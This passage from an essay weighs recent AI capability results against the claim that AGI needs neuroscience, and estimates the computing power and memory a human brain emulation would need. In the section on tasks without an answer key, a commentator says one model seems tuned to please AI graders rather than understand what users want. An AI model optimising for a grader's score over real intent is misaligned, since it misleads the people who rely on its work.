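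Sutton's bitter lesson also fits language models less neatly than it seems to. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn first from text that people wrote. Sutton wanted machines that discover things as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have discovered. For this reason, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he doubted that language models were a clear case of the lesson. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

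The economist Brad DeLong, reposting Sutton's essay in 2025, asks which problems it holds for. In Sutton's examples, a computer can easily score millions of its own attempts, because a game has a winner and a transcript is right or wrong. This suggests that general methods may do much less well where it is hard to check whether an answer is good. Sutton's four fields are also a small sample, and his explanation relies on computing continuing to get cheaper, a trend Dettmers thinks has nearly stopped.

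### What engineered AI has done

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later after running it through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

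This is unusually good evidence because no earlier proof existed for the model to have memorised, and because the checkers apply fixed rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on a human judge who might mistake fluent writing for reasoning. But Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, and wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human yet understands the proof.

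The Remote Labor Index covers more ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, the company's newest general model, and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

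Robot control is a better test of the NeuroAI programme, whose supporters expected movement and perception to take most of the work. In the RoboDojo benchmark, a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots.

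Anthropic says the improvement extends to robotics tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. One of its employees, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), said that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". That is premature, because the model still loses a third of the marks in a simulator, which has only the physical difficulties that programmers build into it. Jumping through trees like a squirrel is a long way off. Still, a general model more than doubled its predecessor's score and did better than most of the specialists.

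### Seeing, and being right every time

The same models make mistakes that a child would notice. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly, and given four tries they could solve every family. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

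So these models mostly have the ability but use it unreliably, which matters more in long jobs than in short ones. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step job right 97 per cent of the time, it will get all 50 right only about 22 per cent of the time, unless it notices and fixes its errors.

The result looks less damning given that people also make mistakes on easy questions if they answer enough of them. In addition, Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions on which at least one of five models had failed in May or June 2026, so it overstates how often models fail at easy things in general. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the leading models had made significant progress on the exam by November.

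Most of the remaining trouble is with visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on the exam. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Other tests show the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles, attributing 53 per cent to perception, 41 per cent to inferring things the picture doesn't show directly, and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. Before GPT-6 Astra's results were added to *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 461 of its 2,876 items in all three runs. They did worst at counting, where all eight failed 62 per cent of the counting items.

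These percentages come from visual tests, so they don't show how large the weakness is across everything a model does. They do fit part of Zador and colleagues' 2022 argument, that the abilities animals have had longest are the hard ones to engineer. The visual system is also the part of the brain that neuroscientists know best, and AI has already borrowed from it once, so it is a sensible place to look for more ideas. But *FlowBench* gives a reason not to assume that models need them. When motion changed which of two objects was nearer, people chose correctly only 54 per cent of the time, and every mistake was the answer that had been right before the motion.

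### Tasks without an answer key

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Sutton's examples would suggest a gap in roughly the same place. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a proof checker can score a million attempts overnight, but nobody can judge business plans that quickly.

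In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The result reflects one employer's standards, but a job there includes many decisions that no benchmark evaluates.

Ethan Mollick's review in One Useful Thing better shows what goes wrong. Mollick, a business professor, asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper on it. The model chose a good question and found that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17 per cent when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model added an analysis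 in response to every criticism and never cut anything. A website it made about a famously hard literature course was accurate but joyless. The model fixed such faults within minutes once they were pointed out, but it hadn't found them itself.

Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He says the model solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If so, training against a score has made the model better at some things and worse at judging what a person wants.

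These are impressions from two heavy users, and taste is hard to measure. Atilgan would say the models lack judgement because they lack hunger and fatigue. A simpler explanation is that developers have had no easy way to reward good judgement. If that is right, the gap should narrow when someone finds a better way to score open-ended work, even if the machine has no body.

### Learning on the job

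Learning is the most important gap for the definition of AGI used here, which includes tasks that are new to the system. A model can learn within a single session, from the text and images it has received so far. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test from a foundation that Chollet co-founded. Players get small games without instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, and Astra had scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

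Such a large rise in eight months makes it hard to maintain that engineered AI can only repeat what it saw in training. But a game is short, and playing it doesn't change the model's connections. Over a year, a new employee learns which customers exaggerate and which of the boss's deadlines are real, and remembers this without consulting notes. An AI agent can keep notes and consult them, which may be enough for facts and procedures. It is less clear that notes could replace practice in a skill that is hard to put into words.

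Developers can also retrain a model on new data, but they do this in large batches, and a general update won't teach a model the habits of a particular office. Training each copy separately on its own experience would risk overwriting what it already knew. Zador and colleagues think the brain solves this problem with two memory systems.

### From reasoning to AGI

The Riemann proof refutes the claim that high-level reasoning can be achieved in only one way. Claude runs on conventional chips and wasn't built by scanning a brain, yet it helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. It did depend on human brains, because it learned from what people had written, but every student of mathematics depends on other people's brains in the same way.

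The claim that AGI needs neuroscience has not been refuted, because the AI systems offered as counterexamples don't yet do everything that people can do. It would be close to refuted if AGI meant only the ability to do expert work on a computer. Under the broader definition used here, the answer depends on whether engineers can close the remaining gaps without ideas from neuroscience.

Recent results suggest that engineers can close many of the gaps between today's models and AGI without neuroscience. Scores on freelance work, robot control and unfamiliar games all rose steeply in about a year or less, with no sign that a discovery about the brain was responsible. This evidence isn't conclusive, because AI companies keep many of their methods secret and some of those methods could draw on neuroscience. The gaps that close first are also likely to be the easy ones. The case for needing neuroscience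 is probably strongest for lasting learning from experience, where the brain clearly does something that today's models don't. Even there, a solution borrowed from the hippocampus would show that neuroscience had helped, but not that it was necessary, since engineers might have found another solution.

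## How much computation an emulated human brain would need

The estimates of the brain's computation quoted so far range from 10^15 to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Some of the difference comes from the choice of model, and some from estimating two different quantities. The first is the computation a machine needs to do the tasks a brain does by any method, which is all that AGI requires. The second is the computation an emulation needs to reproduce the way the brain does them, which is usually more.

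### Matching what the brain does

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts about the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks, rather than to emulate the brain. Like Sandberg's proof of existence, Carlsmith's figures can show that a certain amount of computing is enough, but not that a machine needs that much. He also assumes that the right software is available, though it may be very hard to write.

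Carlsmith considers four ways to estimate the computation needed. The functional method starts with the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second could do the retina's job, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain and nobody fully knows what better candidates, such as the visual cortex, do.

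The limit method starts from the brain's power supply. At Landauer's minimum of 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, a 20-watt brain can erase at most

20 W ÷ (3 × 10^−21 J) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

If imitating each erasure takes at most one FLOP, this is also a ceiling on the FLOP/s required. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed such ceilings, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

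In the communication method, researchers estimate how much traffic passes between neurons, then assume that brains have the same ratio of traffic to arithmetic as computers. The research group AI Impacts got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s this way. Carlsmith reports the result but did not vet it.

He relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the work that the brain's cells do. Its core is a multiplication:

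synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

At the low end this gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and at the high end 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The spike rates look low compared with clinical recordings, which often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. One estimate is that more than 90 per cent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Energy use also limits the average rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and he estimated the real average at 0.16. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second. If the true rate were 10 per second, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise tenfold.

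One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, since that takes a single addition. Real synapses act more gradually, because their channels open and close over about 20 milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model this process, which is well within Carlsmith's 100.

### Firing, learning and everything else

Besides modeling how spikes pass between neurons, an emulation has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has a thousand to ten thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model usually has to update each neuron a thousand or more times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. These two effects roughly cancel, and Carlsmith again estimates 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

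Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse for learning. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse takes perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update, and training an artificial network by gradient descent takes about twice as much computation per step as running it. Slower changes should need very little computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 per cent of the spines that carry many synapses appear or vanish in two weeks. Still, Carlsmith counts learning among his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

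Carlsmith makes no separate allowance for hormone-like signals or glial cells, because they are generally slower, less precisely aimed or less frequent than spikes. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a signalling peptide. The oxytocin cells took twenty years to explain, but each releases only about one packet every few seconds, so a computer could keep track of them with almost no computation.

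Adding the budgets together still gives a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These probabilities are his own estimates. He trained as a philosopher, says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low numbers.

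AI systems now provide better evidence for the functional method than he had in 2020. One of his sample tasks was to read a description of a complex software problem and write working code within an hour. Language models now do this routinely, on perhaps 8 to 16 H100s, which have a combined peak of about 10^16 FLOP/s and serve many users at once. So 10^16 FLOP/s is enough for that task, but it may not be enough for tasks these models still do badly, such as learning on the job.

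### The case for a higher figure

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, who later argued that AGI will not happen, estimated the brain's computation at about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. He objected that the usual multiplication treats dendrites as passive cables, although dendrites produce spikes that can open channels in neighbouring branches and amplify the signals there. He therefore compared a single neuron to a small two-layer convolutional network. He regarded his total as a lower bound because it left out information processing by proteins and genes inside the cell.

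Later measurements support part of this. One team recording from living animals found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies they belonged to. Dettmers also held that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation while the cerebrum performs almost all of its important functions. If that is right, an AGI could do without most of the 10^21, although an emulation would still have to include it.

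The most specific evidence for a high figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. This took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which Carlsmith estimates needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. A hundred billion such networks would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, since a network with a single hidden layer was enough when the team removed their effects.

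This shows that the neuron's behaviour is complex, but not that the brain uses all of that complexity. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, which doesn't mean that a hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. The team also believed that a smaller network might do as well, and they were trying to match the cell's voltage and spike timing very precisely.

There is also a general argument that dendrites can't add much. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, suggested it to Carlsmith. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A point neuron adds them up and applies one nonlinear function, which takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP if the function costs 10. Now give the neuron ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies a function of its own, before the cell body combines the results:

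10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The dendritic branches make the neuron more capable and add 11 per cent to the computation needed to emulate it. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the branches can't compute more functions than the neuron has inputs, so the computation needed can rise at most about elevenfold.

The argument works only if the model processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's estimate counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike a second, about one spike arrives per millisecond and requires one addition. If the model also had to evaluate 100 branches every millisecond, it would do about a thousand times as much computation. This difference shows why Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in the computation needed to determine when a neuron fires.

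### Reproducing how the brain does it

An emulator has to choose a model of the neuron, and each step towards biological realism costs more. The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats the cell as a bucket with a hole in it. Its voltage u follows

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I

where I is the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, u_rest the voltage at rest, and τ the time over which the voltage leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. This takes a handful of operations per step, but the basic version can't imitate common behaviours such as a neuron that fires quickly at first and then slows down.

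Eugene Izhikevich's model adds a second variable, which rises with activity and holds the voltage back. With suitable settings it can fire steadily, in bursts or with a delay. The Hodgkin–Huxley model goes further by describing the ion channels behind the spike:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage and C the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The last three terms are the sodium, potassium and general leak currents. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels have opened, and each has its own equation. A multi-compartment model repeats these equations for every segment of the cell and adds the currents that flow between segments.

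The table gives how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron for a millisecond, then to run 86 billion neurons in real time, without their synapses. The figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Carlsmith, and the molecular row is calculated backwards from a total that Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, gave in a 2018 talk.

| Model | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
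|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 3,450 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Very detailed multi-compartment | 10^10 (a loose guess) | 10^24 |
| Molecular | 5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^29 |

The estimated computation also depends on the time step and on who counts the operations, which is why a neuron model with five compartments appears to need less than three times as much computation as one with a single compartment. Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond to reach high accuracy.

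The figure of 10^10 FLOP per millisecond for a very detailed neuron is probably much too high. Carlsmith, who marks it with a question mark, multiplied the computation needed for Beniaguev's network by a thousand, because Beniaguev's team said the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model. But running time depends on software and hardware as well as on the amount of arithmetic. Each compartment in the five-compartment model needs about 690 FLOP per millisecond. At that rate, a neuron with a thousand compartments would need 690,000 FLOP per millisecond, and a brain of such neurons would need about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Extra ion channels and shorter time steps would raise this, but they would have to raise it more than ten-thousandfold to reach 10^24 FLOP/s.

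Molecular models need so much computation because they must track far more parts and take far shorter time steps. Simulations that follow every atom usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to help modellers set the parameters of simpler models, not to emulate a brain.

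### From 10^15 to 10^30

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the hardware needed for a human emulation as radically uncertain, and quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. One good AI chip might be enough at the low end, while the high end would require about 600 billion copies of the Frontier supercomputer.

The low and high ends of the range assume different levels of detail. The roadmap estimated that a model of whole populations of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, a network of spiking neurons 10^18, a model of the cell's chemistry 10^25 and a model of its protein complexes 10^27. Its estimate for modelling the random behaviour of single molecules, 10^43, is outside the range of 10^15 to 10^30. Even the narrower range that most participants in the Oxford workshop favoured, from spiking networks to cell chemistry, spans a factor of ten million.

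These numbers are very rough. Carlsmith noticed that the entry for spiking networks doesn't match the roadmap's own method, which gives 10^19 FLOP per second (10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second).

### One emulation, worked through

Zanichelli and colleagues analyse two designs. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses that produce a smooth pulse of current for each spike. The more complex one uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which can probably capture some of what dendrites do. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each spike uses up part of a synapse's store of transmitter, which then refills. Both designs leave out glial cells, neuromodulators and long-term plasticity, so neither could form a lasting memory.

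The more complex design updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. In real time it needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s:

| | Number | FLOP per update | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 345 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10^14 | 8 | 1.36 × 10^19 |

A synapse is much simpler than a neuron, but each neuron has about 2,000 synapses. At every step the computer does 345 operations for each neuron and about 16,000 for its synapses. The synapses therefore account for 98 per cent of the work, and simplifying the neuron model would reduce the total by about 2 per cent at most.

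Nearly all of that work is wasted. If a synapse receives one spike a second, then in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps the computer merely works out how far its store has refilled. Event-driven simulation skips those steps. Let x be the fraction of the store that is full, and x₀ its value just after the last spike. After a time t,

x = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−t/τ)

where τ sets how fast the store refills. Suppose a spike leaves the store half full, τ is 0.8 seconds and the next spike arrives a second later. The formula gives x = 0.86 in one calculation, where the step-by-step method would have taken 10,000. The synapse's other variables also fade exponentially, so the computer can leave them alone until they are needed.

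Updating a synapse this way takes about 100 FLOP instead of 8, because exponentials take many operations to compute. But at one spike a second, each synapse needs one update a second instead of 10,000, which takes 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000. All the synapses together then need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the whole emulation needs 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

That is 44 times less than before, and the neurons now account for about 95 per cent of the computation. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to convert to the same method because their voltage never stops changing. As long as they need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, removing the synapses altogether would reduce the earlier total only by a factor of 47. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore overstate the reduction when they write that event-driven synapses cut the total by several orders of magnitude even in this design. In practice the reduction would be smaller,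 since computers handle scattered events less efficiently than orderly ones.

The event-driven emulation brings the answers to the two questions much closer together. It needs about 320 times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, whereas the step-by-step emulation needs 14,000 times that figure. Most of the original gap came from updating idle synapses, which the biology doesn't require. Most of the remaining gap comes from modelling the neuron's ion channels, and it would largely disappear if Izhikevich's neurons were good enough.

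### Why memory becomes the limit

An H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s only when it multiplies large matrices. Brain simulations mostly can't use the circuits that do this, and the rest of the chip does about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. At that rate, the step-by-step emulation needs about 209,000 chips for its arithmetic.

Moving the data would be much harder. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading them all 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so the emulation would need about nine million of them. Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has 100,000, so its memory would be about 90 times too slow for the step-by-step version. This casts doubt on Zanichelli and colleagues' suggestion that Colossus could run a human emulation. They put its speed at over 100 exaFLOPS (10^20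 FLOP/s), but that figure relies on the matrix circuits.

Event-driven simulation solves most of this problem. The arithmetic then needs about 5,000 chips. Reading and writing the synapses that receive spikes needs about 3,600 chips if memory runs at full speed, or 12,000 to 36,000 if the scattered data slows memory to a third to a tenth of that speed.

But a synapse that does nothing still has to be stored. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill about 3 petabytes. Long-term plasticity requires more information about each one, such as its recent spikes and calcium level, which brings the total to about 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so

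3 × 10^15 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 37,500 chips

5 × 10^15 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 62,500 chips

At least seven in eight of those chips would be there for their memory, not their arithmetic.

Estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 chips therefore hold only if the data can be compressed. Storing some numbers at half precision would reduce 5 petabytes to about 3.5 or 4.5, which would still require roughly 44,000 to 56,000 chips. To go much lower, the operators would have to delete the weakest synapses. The emulation would need 25,000 chips if the total fell to 2 petabytes, and 12,500 if it fell to 1. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such deletions. They are also risky for an emulation that is supposed to learn, since experience might later have strengthened some of the deleted synapses.

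Running the emulation at a tenth of real time would take a tenth of the FLOP/s but the same amount of memory, so slowing it down doesn't solve the memory problem. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, has over 5.4 petabytes of memory, just enough for the version with plasticity. Supercomputers' memory has long grown more slowly than their speed. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory.

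The links between chips are another constraint. If the emulation were spread over 40,000 chips, each would hold about two million neurons. A chip would take about 11 microseconds to calculate one step for its neurons, leaving the rest of the 100-microsecond step to update synapses and exchange spikes with other chips. That looks feasible in theory, but human-scale simulations so far have run much slower than real time, even with simpler neuron models.

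### Experiments that would narrow the range

The best test of the highest estimates would be one that Beniaguev and colleagues proposed: teaching a single living neuron to do something their seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, it would have far more useful computing power than most models give it. Paul Christiano, another adviser whom Carlsmith consulted, was very sceptical that it would learn. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the experimenters might have trained the cell the wrong way.

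Researchers also don't know how often dendrites produce, during ordinary behaviour, the effects that make the detailed models need so much computation. They can't yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, or stimulate them all in a chosen pattern. If those effects turned out to be rare, a computer could calculate them only when they happened.

Researchers can test how much detail a model of neurons needs by controlling the light that enters a retina and recording the spikes that leave it. In one set of results, a simple model's predictions for a natural film had a correlation of 80 per cent with the cells' real responses, while the cells' responses to repeated showings had a correlation of 85 to 90 per cent with each other. A model that used more computation would therefore have little room to improve on the simple one. The test is only partial, though, because signals in a retina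 flow almost entirely one way and some prominent kinds of dendritic processing don't occur there.

Zanichelli and colleagues, like Schons, recommend recording activity across the whole nervous system of a small animal, such as a worm, a young zebrafish or a fruit fly, and then mapping that same nervous system. Researchers could then build models of it at several levels of detail and find the point at which more detail stops improving the predictions, especially for experiments that switch particular neurons on or off. In an existing benchmark, ZAPBench, models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons from the previous 10 seconds. It samples each neuron only about once a second, too slowly to show whether a model gets the timing of individual spikes right. Results from small animals may also not carry over to mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more complex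 shapes.

Counting human synapses accurately would be a much easier project. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest mapping tiny samples from many areas of several people's brains. This would remove much of the uncertainty about how much memory an emulation needs, because memory rises in direct proportion to the number of synapses, though it wouldn't show how much detail a model needs. If the brain has 10^15 synapses instead of 1.7 × 10^14, an uncompressed emulation would need about 200,000 chips without long-term plasticity and 400,000 with it.

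## What brain simulations have cost and shown so far

Since 2005 several teams have run models with at least as many neurons as a human brain, but with simplified neurons and largely invented wiring. Other teams have modelled fewer neurons in more detail, or have worked on worms and flies, whose nervous systems are small enough to map.

### Models as large as a human brain

Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the two-variable neuron model, finished the first of these runs on 27 October 2005. It had 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. One second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, according to the account from his website in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. The slowdown was therefore

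50 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 4.32 million

The processors couldn't hold that many synapses in memory, so the program recomputed the connections at every step. The model produced some of the rhythms that electrodes pick up from real brains. But Izhikevich had left out plasticity, according to *large brain simulations*, so the model couldn't have learned anything even if it had run for longer.

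Later runs were much faster. In 2012 IBM and a US national laboratory simulated 530 billion very simple neurons, about six times as many as a person has, 1,542 times slower than real time. Japan's K computer took about 41 minutes to simulate one second of a network with 1.86 billion neurons, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). Popular Science's *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Create Super-Detailed Model Of 1 Second* reported that a similar run on the same machine mainly tested the computer and its software and revealed little about the brain.

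In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues tried to copy the broad structure of one person's brain. They scanned a co-author and divided the brain into about 24,000 blocks called voxels. They gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter and connected the voxels according to the nerve fibres the scanner detected between them. The resulting model had 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. On 14,012 GPUs, each second of activity took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate, depending on how often the neurons fired. Even at the faster speed, each simulated second used 253 GPU-hours, so simulating one day would cost about $22 million at a dollar per GPU-hour.

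In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion in *CerebroSim*, using 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The run sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, only about 1 per cent of the nodes' theoretical peak. Much of the difficulty lies in moving small pieces of data. The average message between processes is 357 bytes, but network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so the simulator bundles messages going the same way. Because spikes take time to travel along axons, the network can also deliver a spike that isn't due for another 75 steps while the processors compute the steps in between.

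Feng and colleagues also revived Izhikevich's method of regenerating synapses instead of storing them. In a test on less than 1 per cent of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent of its previous level. The method works because the synapses never change, so the same random seed always produces the same connections. A model that learned would have to store every change, which would bring back the memory problem. But the team said they left out plasticity because biologists don't know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

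### What the human-scale models did

Lu and colleagues tested their model against brain scans. For a subject at rest, they kept adjusting the strength of the synapses in each voxel so that the simulated scan followed the real one, and reached an average correlation of 0.93. This mostly measures how well they fitted the model, because they tuned it on the same scan. The network they fitted had only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and larger versions gave very similar scans. So the test can't show whether the other 85.8 billion neurons contribute anything.

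In the second test, the subject looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The team worked out from the subject's scan what signals would account for the activity in the primary visual cortex, fed those signals, rather than the pictures, into the same part of the model, and let the activity spread. Across the brain, the simulated scan had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real one. A separate linear formula, fitted to the subject's real scans, turned the model's activity into ratings. These had a correlation of 0.575 with the subject's own ratings, accounting for about a third of their variation. The model itself only carried signals from the subject's visual processing to the formula.

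Feng and colleagues report less about what their model does. They plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal version and an epileptic one, and describe the epileptic version's firing as more irregular and clustered. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and brain scans.

*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), a commentary on Lu's model, estimates that the model contains about a tenth of the brain's synapses. Published counts vary so much that the share could be anywhere from a twentieth to a half. Wang and Aimone also point out that learning takes seconds to months, so researchers would like simulations that run much faster than real time. At 65 times slower than real time, a model that could learn would need 1,300 years to simulate the first 20 years of a person's life.

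### Detail instead of size

The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in Lausanne in 2005, focused on modelling individual cells in detail. Ten years later it had reconstructed a third of a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex, with about 30,000 neurons and 36 million synapses. According to Hebrew University's *towards a digital brain*, each neuron had about 500 compartments and each compartment needed more than ten equations, so every time step required solving about 100 million equations.

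The project later built a model of 4.2 million detailed neurons in eight areas of the rat's cortex. The reviewers of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* found the results solid, but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them too. Lu's model of 86 billion neurons has much the same problem.

Markram also founded the Human Brain Project, a European programme that began in 2013. He said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The organisers expected €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the European Union, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The programme ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, as Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* notes. An independent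 panel nevertheless judged its ten years very favourably, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. Both can be true because the programme also paid for resources such as a digital atlas of the human brain, which are useful even if nobody simulates one.

The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024. It describes its mission as complete because it had developed the main algorithms for building faithful digital copies of a brain. That may well be a real achievement, but it is much less than building such a copy.

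A much simpler model did better at behaving like a brain. In 2012 a group at the University of Waterloo presented Spaun, which had about two million simple neurons and could do eight tasks, such as remembering a list or working out the rule behind a sequence of numbers. Communications of the ACM pointed out that Blue Brain's simulations at the time couldn't recognise an image or do a simple memory task. Spaun's designers decided what each part should compute and then calculated the synapse strengths that would do it, whereas Blue Brain was trying to get its parameters from biology.

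The most impressive detailed simulation so far is a model of a mouse's whole cortex, which a Japanese and American team ran on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. It has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We* (2025). Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. Blue Brain's supercomputer was about a thousand times slower when simulating a similar number of neurons, but it drew about a hundredth of the power. At Fugaku's usual power draw of about 30 megawatts, simulating one second of mouse cortex activity uses about 270 kilowatt-hours.

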